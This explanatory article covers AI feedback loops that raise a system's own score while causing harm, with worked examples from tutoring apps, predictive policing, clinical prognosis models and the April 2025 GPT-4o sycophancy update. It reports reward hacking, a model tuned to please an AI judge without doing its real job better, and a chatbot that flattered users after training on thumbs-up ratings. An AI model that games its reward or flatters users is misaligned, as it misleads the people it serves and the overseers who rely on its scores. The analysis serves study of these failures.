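# AI feedback loops that look successful by the system's own score while causing harm, and how to govern them

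## What is a feedback loop that counts its own harm as success?

A feedback loop in an AI system is a cycle in which the system's outputs change the world, or the records of it, and those changes later become the system's inputs, training data or score. Such loops arise wherever people act on a model's output, and many are useful. A system's success score is the number that the system, or the team running it, uses to judge whether it is doing well, such as accuracy, watch time, user ratings or task reward. A loop is *self-confirming* when it maintains or raises this score while an outcome that the score does not measure gets worse. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) mentions two of the standard examples: police models that register crime only where officers patrol, and clinical models whose forecast of death can lead doctors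 to withhold curative treatment.

In a hypothetical example, a company sells an app that teaches fractions to ten-year-olds. A model picks each pupil's next lesson, and the company retrains it every month on the app's logs. The company measures success by the share of started lessons that pupils finish, which is initially 70%.

In the first month's logs, pupils finish the short lessons that fill in most of the steps for them and abandon many of the lessons on unlike denominators (a half plus a third, say). After retraining, the model offers more of the short lessons, and completion rises to 80%. Nothing has clearly gone wrong yet, since some of those pupils probably were getting lessons that were too hard.

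By the second month, the pupils have had weeks with little practice at finding a common denominator, so they give up sooner when a hard lesson comes up. The logs now correctly show hard lessons going even worse than before, so the model offers fewer of them and completion reaches 88%.

By the third month, the app rarely offers a hard lesson, so the logs contain almost no evidence about whether any pupil could manage one. Completion is at 94%, and the company announces its best quarter. A paper test would show that fewer pupils can add a half and a third than in last year's class, but the score doesn't include such a test.

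A test of real teaching software found a gap between how often learners came back and how much they learned. *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week randomised test on more than 5,700 users of an app that teaches beginners Muslim prayer. One group followed a fixed sequence of lessons that the app's staff had chosen, another got lessons from collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories chose, and a third got lessons matched to learning goals. Collaborative filtering did best on retention (sessions per learner), while the fixed sequence produced the highest mastery. The mastery measure is rough because it adds up each learner's best quiz result on every topic and counts an untried topic as zero, so the fixed sequence may have scored higher partly by giving learners more quizzes.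 The review *Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that learning is harder to measure than revenue or engagement.

### The four conditions

The fractions app goes wrong because four things are true of it at once:

1. Its output changes the world or the record. Easy lessons leave pupils out of practice and leave gaps in the logs.
2. The change returns to the system as data or reward.
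3. The score rewards the change, or at least does not fall because of it.
4. The harm falls outside the score.

Without any one of these, the company would have a different problem, and an easier one.

If the output changed nothing, the company would face ordinary error. A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain, so a wrong one shows up in the error statistics and forecasters can work on it. Feedback loops are therefore less common in weather prediction than in product recommendation or medical diagnosis, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of work on predictions that alter what they predict.

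If the change never returned to the system, what remained would be a one-off failure of measurement. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes an experiment of this sort with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with a plain GPT-4-style chatbot did 48% better in practice than a control group, then 17% worse in an exam without it. Anyone who judged the chatbot by practice scores would have got the direction of the effect wrong. But the experimenters did not feed those scores back into the chatbot, so nothing pushed it towards giving away still more answers, and a single exam was enough to expose the damage. (A version with teacher-designed hints raised practice scores by 127% and left exam results about level with the control group's.)

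Sometimes the change a system causes lowers its own score. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same side road. The road jams, the predicted journey times turn out wrong, and the operator can see that something needs fixing.

In the remaining case, reinforcement causes no harm outside the score. The easy lessons might build pupils' confidence, for example, and help them go on to master fractions at their own pace. Completion would still climb from 70% to 94%. Nobody could tell the good app from the bad one by looking at that curve, which makes self-confirming loops harder than the other three problems.

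### Neighbouring ideas

Lesson completion is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the learning the company wants. The usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats Manheim and Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms behind the law, and the "extremal" one fits the app best. Over the ordinary range of lessons, finishing and learning are correlated. Optimisation then pushes lessons outside that range, until they are so easy that finishing one is little evidence of learning.

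El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which increasing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large gaps occur. Self-confirming loops fall under the strong form.

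*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a strict definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising an imperfect proxy must lower expected performance on the true objective. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, puts the telltale sign in symbols. Let Ĵ(π) be the expected proxy score of a policy π (a rule for producing outputs) and J(π) its expected true reward. The sign of trouble between step t and step t+1 is

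Ĵ(π at t+1) > Ĵ(π at t), while J(π at t+1) < J(π at t).

The fractions app fits both inequalities, but Wahi's comparison holds the mix of tasks fixed and changes only the policy. In a self-confirming loop, the people change too. The app found no trick in the scoring rule, and its score rose partly because its logs came from pupils who had got worse at fractions. Wahi also points out that an optimiser can exploit a scorer's weakness without representing it, by keeping whatever scores well. Likewise, the app can make pupils weaker without the model or anyone at the company aiming for that.

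*Performativity* is the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" performs the act of promising. *Distribution shift* is any change over time in the data a model receives. A hospital's data can shift because the population ages, or because a triage model changes when patients arrive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second kind of shift, which the model itself causes, and describes a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

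Performativity and Goodhart's law overlap, but Kehrenberg and colleagues warn against treating them as the same thing. In the concert traffic example, the prediction fails even though nobody is gaming a measure.

The mathematics of performativity explains why an accurate model may still cause harm. Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise once it is in use. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest expected error on a fixed body of data. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected error on D(θ), the data it brought about. Retraining on those data then returns the same model. The fractions app is nearly stable by its third month, so a fourth round of retraining would change little. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest expected error of all models when each is tested on the data it brings about. Both definitions consider only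 error, so they leave out harm to pupils unless someone writes it into the loss.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought nearly the opposite, that a forecast published with enough authority would necessarily invalidate itself. Perdomo also finds that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

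### Reinforcing and self-correcting loops

A reinforcing loop amplifies a change and a self-correcting loop damps it. Control engineers call these positive and negative feedback. Pagan and colleagues point out that other writers cause confusion by using "negative" to mean "bad".

Many reinforcing loops do good. A borrower repays a loan, the credit score goes up, and the next loan is easier to get. A well-chosen lesson prepares a pupil to finish a harder one, and the system's logs then provide evidence for offering harder lessons. A reinforcing loop can also settle at a steady state instead of growing without limit, and a bad steady state may look like a mature and reliable product.

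Self-correcting loops can mislead in the other direction, because raw accuracy counts the harms they prevent as wrong predictions. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital model that predicts which discharged patients will soon return. A high-risk prediction prompts follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the prediction turns out false. Krueger and colleagues make the same point about collision alerts, which prevent the crashes they predict.

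### Where the decision feeds back

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by which part of the machine-learning pipeline a decision affects. The pipeline starts with the people who turn up, followed by their real characteristics, the measurements of those characteristics, the training set, the model and the decision. They identified five types of loop through discussion, then checked the scheme against 27 recent papers.

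| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so new recordings come from native speakers |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The measurements that go into the model | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
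| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A hiring model gets data on the skills of the people the firm hired and of nobody else |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high predicted risk of default brings a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier |

One system can contain several of these loops. The fractions app has an individual loop, because pupils lose practice, and an ML model loop, because hard lessons drop out of the logs.

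The type of loop does not determine whether it does harm. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups, switching on one kind of loop at a time. With a sampling loop, the less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. A feature loop improved the recommender's accuracy. The recommender initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new clicks reduced that error to about zero.

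The outcome loop came closest to a loop that counts its own harm as success. Each recommendation made a click 20% more likely, and each omission made one 20% less likely. The model started out unbiased, but retraining fitted it to the clicks it had helped produce. Its estimates settled about 0.2 above one group's true interest and 0.2 below the other's, yet they looked fine when compared with the clicks. These are toy simulations with the effects built in, so they show what each loop can do, but not how often it happens in practice.

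### Three meanings of "the system scores itself"

Often the phrase refers to a metric on a dashboard. People use it to decide what to keep, so the loop depends on their decisions and they can break it by looking at something else. In the prayer-app test, where retention and mastery were calculated from the same logs, a manager who watched retention would have kept collaborative filtering, while one who watched mastery would have kept the fixed sequence.

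The score can also be a training reward, which an algorithm adjusts the system to increase without a person reviewing each step. In an early example, *Reasoning from data rather than theory* (Beck and Woolf, 2000) trained a tutoring agent on simulated pupils, with a reward inversely proportional to the time a pupil took to solve a problem. In a trial with 120 sixth-graders, pupils with the trained tutor took 27.7 seconds per problem, against 39.7 seconds for pupils with the ordinary version. Either better hints or easier problems could produce that saving, and the agent would receive the same reward. There was no live feedback loop, because the agent had learned from a simulation built on earlier pupils' records. Developers who train chatbots on users' thumbs-up ratings do create a live loop, and the best-known case of one going wrong is a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

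The third meaning concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Some of them keep written notes on what they did and how it went, and consult these before the next task. The score is then the agent's own judgement of its past actions, for instance a note that granting refunds earned praise. The habit is stored in the text, so it can form without a training run. Wahi describes a related case from a production system, in which an automatic process revised a model's standing instructions to raise its score from a second model acting as judge. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge rated highly. The pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change. An agent grading its own past work lacks even a separate judge. People can at least read stored text, compare versions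 and restore an old one, though Wahi cautions that a small change in wording can alter behaviour in ways a reader would not expect.

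## How can a system's own data confirm its mistake?

A system's data can support a mistake in two ways. In selective observation, the system collects evidence mainly where it already predicts it will find something, which skews the record even though the world hasn't changed. In self-fulfilling prediction, people act on a forecast and cause the outcome it predicted, so the record is accurate but the forecast has made things worse. Researchers have analyzed the first in a small mathematical model of police patrols and the second in one of cancer treatment.

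### Patrols that find crime where they go

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a precinct with one officer and two areas, A and B. Each day the officer visits one area. Any crime the officer finds there goes into the records, which determine where the officer is likely to go next. The paper calls these crimes *discovered* incidents, as opposed to the *reported* incidents that residents phone in. The goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime, so that an area with 30% of the precinct's crime gets 30% of the officer's days.

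The model is a simplified version of PredPol, once the most widely used crime-forecasting software in the United States. PredPol borrowed its mathematics from earthquake aftershocks. Its forecast for area r at time t is

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i)),

where μ_r is the area's background rate and the sum runs over the area's past incidents, at times t_i. Each incident raises the forecast for its own area by θω, and the effect then fades at a speed set by ω. The formula uses only incidents on record, so a crime that nobody recorded has no effect on it.

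Ensign and colleagues replace this formula with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded incidents in A and black balls for recorded incidents in B. Each day runs as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random. Red sends the officer to A and black to B.
2. Put the ball back.
3. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the visited area's true crime rate. If that happens, add one more ball of the same colour.

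This is a generous picture of policing, because the officer has no prejudices and records everything correctly.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. If 62% of the balls are red, the officer spends about 62% of days in A and so finds about 62% of the new incidents there. On average, the new data match the old data, whatever the old data were. The red share fluctuates at first, while each new ball still changes it noticeably, and then settles.

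It settles at a random value from a Beta distribution, whose density at a red share of x is proportional to

x^(n_A − 1) · (1 − x)^(n_B − 1),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The crime rate doesn't appear in the formula. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With 609 red and 379 black balls, which are the incident counts of two Oakland areas in the paper, the final share will almost certainly lie within a few percentage points of 62%. So a short history leaves the result to luck, and a long one preserves whatever imbalance the old records had. Running the system for longer doesn't help in either case. An officer who picked the area by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the two were the same.

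Now let the crime rates differ slightly, at 10% in A and 11% in B. The right split gives A 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. When a share x of the balls is red, the red share of *new* balls is on average

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B).

If the precinct starts at exactly the right split, this comes to 45.2%. The new records therefore lower A's share below the correct value, the officer visits A less often, and the next records lower A's share further. B's higher crime rate counts twice, because B gets more visits and each visit is more likely to find a crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100%.

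A department might well score such a system by the share of discovered crimes that fall in the area with the highest forecast. That score is about 55% at the right split of patrols and climbs towards 100% as patrols move to B, which makes the loop self-confirming. Meanwhile, crime in A continues at the same rate with no police there to see it, and people in B live under constant patrol.

With crime rates as close as 10% and 11%, and a system that keeps every old incident in its data, the runaway would take practically forever. B's count grows roughly in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1, so from an even start A's count would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B held 90% of the balls. A wider gap between the crime rates speeds up the runaway, and so does discarding old incidents, because each new one then carries more weight.

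The paper's simulations use estimates of daily drug crime in Oakland, 3.69 incidents in one area and 2.82 in the other, and give each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, in proportion to its share of the crime. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn was sending all the patrols there.

### What residents' reports change

Police departments also record crimes that residents report, and the model assumes that those calls come in at the true crime rate wherever the officer happens to be. Let w_d be the weight on discovered incidents and w_r the weight on reported ones, with the two adding up to 1. A's long-run share of patrols, x, then solves

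w_d(λ_B − λ_A)x² − [w_d(λ_B − λ_A) + w_r(λ_A + λ_B)]x + w_rλ_A = 0.

For crime rates of 10% and 11%, the solutions are:

| Weight on discovered incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 0% | 47.6% (correct) |

Even a few reports keep A from losing all its patrols, and at equal weights the error is only about one percentage point, which is probably good enough for areas this similar. But the error grows as the areas' crime rates diverge. With crime rates of 10% and 30% and equal weights, A gets 17.7% of patrols when it should get 25%. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is a problem because forecasts are useful only when areas differ.

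Victims' crime reports are also biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where victims seldom went to the police got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they actually had. The simulation had no feedback loop, so removing one would not have fixed the forecasts.

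### A repair for the urn

The repair comes from looking at how fast each area's record grows. If the officer spends a share x of days in A, discovered incidents from A arrive at a rate of xλ_A and those from B at a rate of (1 − x)λ_B. The visit shares are what spoil the comparison. Ensign and colleagues therefore add one step. When the officer discovers a crime, draw a second ball, and add the new incident to the urn only if the second ball has the other colour. An incident in A then survives with probability 1 − x and an incident in B with probability x, so the records grow at these rates:

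- A: x · λ_A · (1 − x)
- B: (1 − x) · λ_B · x

Both rates contain the factor x(1 − x), which cancels in their ratio. New balls therefore arrive in the ratio λ_A : λ_B, however the officer's time is divided. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the urn settles near 48% A balls and 52% B balls.

For example, suppose a poor start sends the officer to A on 90% of days. Without the filter, the system counts 0.09 discovered incidents a day from A and 0.011 from B, so A looks about eight times as bad. With the filter, it counts 0.009 and 0.0099, which is the correct ratio of 10 to 11.

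The filter discards about 81% of discovered incidents at that split, so learning is slow. Another version keeps every incident and weights it in inverse proportion to how often officers visit the area. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and use it when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Neither version works for an area that nobody visits, because x(1 − x) is then zero.

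The filter works on the data going into a forecasting program, so a police department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's published algorithm, training the algorithm each day on the previous 180 days of incidents and repeating each simulated year 300 times. Unfiltered forecasts varied widely from run to run and didn't converge on the correct split. Filtered forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct split. When the data included residents' reports, the researchers filtered only the incidents that police had discovered.

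To use the filter, a department would need to know where its officers went, and discovered incidents would need to reflect crime equally well in both areas. Suppose A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, but officers in B record a minor offence as a second incident every time they find a crime. The filter would settle on a split of 33% for A and 67% for B, because it corrects for where officers go but not for what they do there. Ensign and colleagues accept that the filter might fail once discovered incidents no longer track crime.

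The urn model also has only two areas, and extending it to many areas, each with a small chance of a visit, would probably be technically difficult, according to the paper. In the model, patrols don't affect crime. If patrols do deter crime, officers will find less of it in the places they visit most, which counteracts the runaway feedback.

### What happened in real cities

The best-known evidence, also from a simulation, is in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income parts of the city had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, although estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly. In the simulation, PredPol's algorithm, run on the police records for every day of 2011, would have targeted black residents at about twice the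 rate of white residents.

That first skewed forecast came from old records alone, without feedback. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that officers would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra incidents back into the algorithm. The forecast gap between targeted and untargeted places widened over time. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows what extra detection would do to the forecast but doesn't measure how much extra detection there is.

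PredPol's defence, quoted in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, was that it didn't forecast drug crimes, precisely because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Others objected that the product used crime reports and not arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the Oakland data were in fact a version of the department's crime reports. PredPol's point about drug crimes still seems fair, because burglaries and car thefts reach the police mostly through their victims.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

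In other simulations, the problem came from the feedback rather than PredPol's formula. Semsar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chapman and colleagues simulated PredPol on randomly scattered crimes. Hot spots appeared within 48 days, but none appeared once they removed the feedback. In their own 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found the same kind of loop in ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes and needs no machine learning. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing at first, but their bias grew faster. In some runs the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods, so its direction depends on the city and its records.

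There is much less field evidence. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), two of whom (Brantingham and Mohler) co-founded PredPol, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Officers received a daily map of 20 boxes to patrol, and each day was randomly assigned to use boxes chosen by either the algorithm or a police analyst. The ethnic mix of arrests didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those boxes also had more reported crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

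This is decent evidence that the algorithm didn't immediately skew arrests compared with the analysts, but weak evidence about feedback loops. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car crime, and no division took part for more than 239 days. Algorithm days and analyst days also took place in the same divisions, so a slow distortion of the records would have affected both. The doubling of arrests also suggests what could happen to a system that learns from arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if the algorithm learns instead from arrests or from crimes that officers have discretion over.

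The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 forecasts from 2018 by Geolitica, formerly PredPol, for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a crime later reported. Plainfield officials said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols, so the feedback loop probably never started there. The software was therefore just inaccurate, and an outsider could show this by comparing its forecasts with crime reports.

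The Markup (2021) analysed real PredPol forecasts for 38 places, but only Plainfield's police supplied more than a day's worth of data on where officers had patrolled. Without such data, nobody can tell whether a crime was recorded because the forecast was right or because an officer was sent there to find something.

Standalone forecasting products have since declined. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* (2026), a review by the US think tank R Street Institute, reports that Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 and that Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. A randomised evaluation of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and its customers moved to SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter), which told The Markup it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

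Software that directs patrols is still spreading. SoundThinking (2025) announced that its patrol tool, ResourceRouter, more than doubled its number of customers in 2024. In Britain, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police as a deployed example of hot-spot mapping, and lists feedback loops among the risks. It is an open question whether any of these tools has a runaway loop.

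### Forecasts that bring about their own outcome

Better records would solve much of the policing problem, since anyone who looked for the crime in area A could find it. But they would not help when a doctor withholds treatment because of a pessimistic forecast and the patient dies. The hospital's record of the death is already correct, and it matches the forecast even if treatment would have saved the patient.

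van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, study models that forecast a patient's outcome and thereby influence treatment. They assume a yes-or-no outcome, a yes-or-no treatment and a single yes-or-no feature of the patient, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Before the model arrives, doctors treat everybody or nobody. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold.

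Their definitions compare the periods before and after:

- A model is *harmful* to a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one.
- A model is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.

AUC measures discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who survived had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. A model that ranks at random scores 0.5, and one that ranks perfectly scores 1.

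In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best forecasts, reasoning that a longer life justifies the side effects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the patients who gain least from it.

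An invented example shows the effect on AUC. A hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours, of whom 70 survive with or without radiotherapy, and 100 with fast tumours, of whom 50 survive with it and 30 without it. The hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only the slow group. For a yes-or-no feature, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint shows. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow tumours, and specificity is the share of the dead who had fast ones.

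| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 70/120 = 0.583 | 70/100 = 0.70 |
| Specificity | 50/80 = 0.625 | 70/100 = 0.70 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die, and the model's AUC rises by about 0.10. The model's forecasts are the same as before, but they rank patients better because the hospital has widened the gap between the two groups. Someone who saw only the AUC would think the model had improved with use.

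These numbers aren't especially extreme. In their own numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models at moderate treatment effects, some with AUC gains above 0.1. They also prove that accuracy on historical data doesn't protect against this. If treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, AUC rises or stays the same after deployment, however well or badly the model ranked patients before.

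### Why a higher AUC can mean harm or benefit

It would be convenient if a rising AUC always meant harm, but the same rise can accompany a real improvement. Since the old policy was the same for everyone, the new one changes treatment for only one of the two groups. AUC goes up when the groups' outcomes move apart and down when they move together. Whether that is good depends on which group moved, and van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the cases:

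| Whom the model selects for treatment | Policy before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The top row shows the radiotherapy example. Patients with good forecasts get the same treatment as before, so the gap in outcomes between the two groups can only have widened because patients with poor forecasts did worse. In the second row, patients with good forecasts get a new treatment because of the model, and the gap widens because they do even better.

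The bottom row matters for much ordinary preventive medicine. In a reversed version of the radiotherapy example, the hospital first treats no one, then uses a model of death risk to treat the patients with fast tumours. Survival rises from 50% to 60%, but AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A team that judged the model by AUC might withdraw it, and survival would fall back to 50%. The paper suggests that this kind of effect could be one reason a deployed model does poorly in a later validation, although another is that the model doesn't work in a new hospital.

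A team can use the table only if it knows what doctors did before they started using the model, which the AUC figures alone don't show.

### Calibration, and how refitting hides the problem

Calibration and discrimination are separate tests. If a model is calibrated, half the patients to whom it gives a 50% chance of survival will survive. AUC, which measures discrimination, depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model can rank patients well even if all its percentages are wrong.

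In the radiotherapy illustration, checking calibration does reveal a problem. The model was calibrated on the old records, with predicted survival rates of 70% for slow tumours and 50% for fast ones. After deployment, only 30% of patients with fast tumours survive, a 20-point gap that should be easy to notice.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about this. Suppose a model is calibrated on historical data and then guides treatment. It stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every type of patient, either the treatment policy didn't change or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. A model that is well calibrated both before and after has therefore changed nothing that matters to patients. Hospitals often take calibration in both periods as reassurance, yet in this setting it means that the model was useless for deciding on treatment.

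So a model must lose calibration whether its use helps patients or harms them. In the reversed example, where the hospital starts treating fast-growing tumours, the model predicts 30% survival for those patients and 50% survive. The direction of the error helps distinguish the two cases here, because patients do better than predicted in this example and worse in the harmful one. But survival can also fall below the prediction because patients are sicker or something else in the hospital has changed, so the alarm doesn't identify the cause.

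When a model loses calibration, the usual response is to refit it on recent data. Suppose the hospital treats anyone with a forecast above 60%. After refitting, the forecast for fast tumours drops from 50% to 30%, which matches the new records. Patients with slow tumours are still above the threshold and those with fast tumours are still below it, so treatment stays the same. The alarm stops, AUC stays at 0.70, and survival stays at 50%. Judged by calibration and AUC, the refitted model looks at least as good as the original did at launch.

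The refitted model is also performatively stable, so further retraining would leave it unchanged. The new records contain no patients with fast tumours who had radiotherapy, just as the urn eventually receives almost no incidents from area A. Someone who thought to look at survival by treatment could still find the mistake in the older records, if the hospital had kept them.

### How far the medical result reaches

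The paper uses only proofs and simulated numbers, so it doesn't show that any particular hospital has harmed patients in this way. It does cite practices that resemble the example. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. That may be right for many of them, but a score that predicts survival accurately can't show whether it is, because it doesn't estimate how much treatment would help.

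For that question, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that estimate outcomes under each treatment option. They consider the best test of safety to be a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model. They intend their table for checking models that hospitals have already deployed without such a trial, not for planning new ones.

The proofs also rely on simplifying assumptions that don't hold in real hospitals. Patients have many features, most of them not yes-or-no, and the mix of patients changes over time. A model could also harm a subgroup defined by something it doesn't measure. The least realistic assumption is probably that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, since in practice they were already choosing whom to treat.

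AUC can still be misleading without that last assumption. Suppose doctors had been giving radiotherapy to a random half of the patients with fast tumours and to all of those with slow ones. Survival in the fast group would then fall from 40% before the model to 30% after it. Overall survival would fall from 55% to 50%, while AUC would rise from about 0.65 to 0.70. The harm and the misleading gain are both about half as large, which would make them harder to notice in a hospital's monthly figures.

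## What happens when user approval is the score?

Evaluators can check a patrol forecast against crime reports and a model's AUC against the number of survivors. User ratings are a weaker check because the user giving the rating is also the one who would have to notice the harm. *Gameable feedback* means ratings that a system can raise by misleading, flattering or harming the people who give them. In chatbots, the usual symptom is *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them.

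### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest record of what happened.

OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and training scores them with several reward signals and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The chosen signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

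The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's account gives no weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. A user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. One possible reply sets out the risks and another praises the user's courage. The total reward is a weighted average of two signals:

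| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The primary signal is unchanged and still scores the candid reply higher, but it counts for less as the thumbs signal gains weight. Once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, the flattering reply gets the higher total score. Suppose two separate changes each shift 20% of the weight towards pleasing the user. Either change would pass a test alone, but together they would produce a model that flatters users. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, so the final checks on the combined model matter a great deal.

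In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model proved too easy to over-optimise. Lambert also reports the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, a user who asks about their own restaurant plan has savings and pride at stake, which a paid rater reading the same plan does not.

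### Why the release checks passed it

OpenAI used four main kinds of check. Offline tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with chat performance and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff chatted with the model to see how it felt to use. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

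The offline tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also helped train it. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. The A/B test could confirm that training had worked, but it was a poor way to check whether the training target was right.

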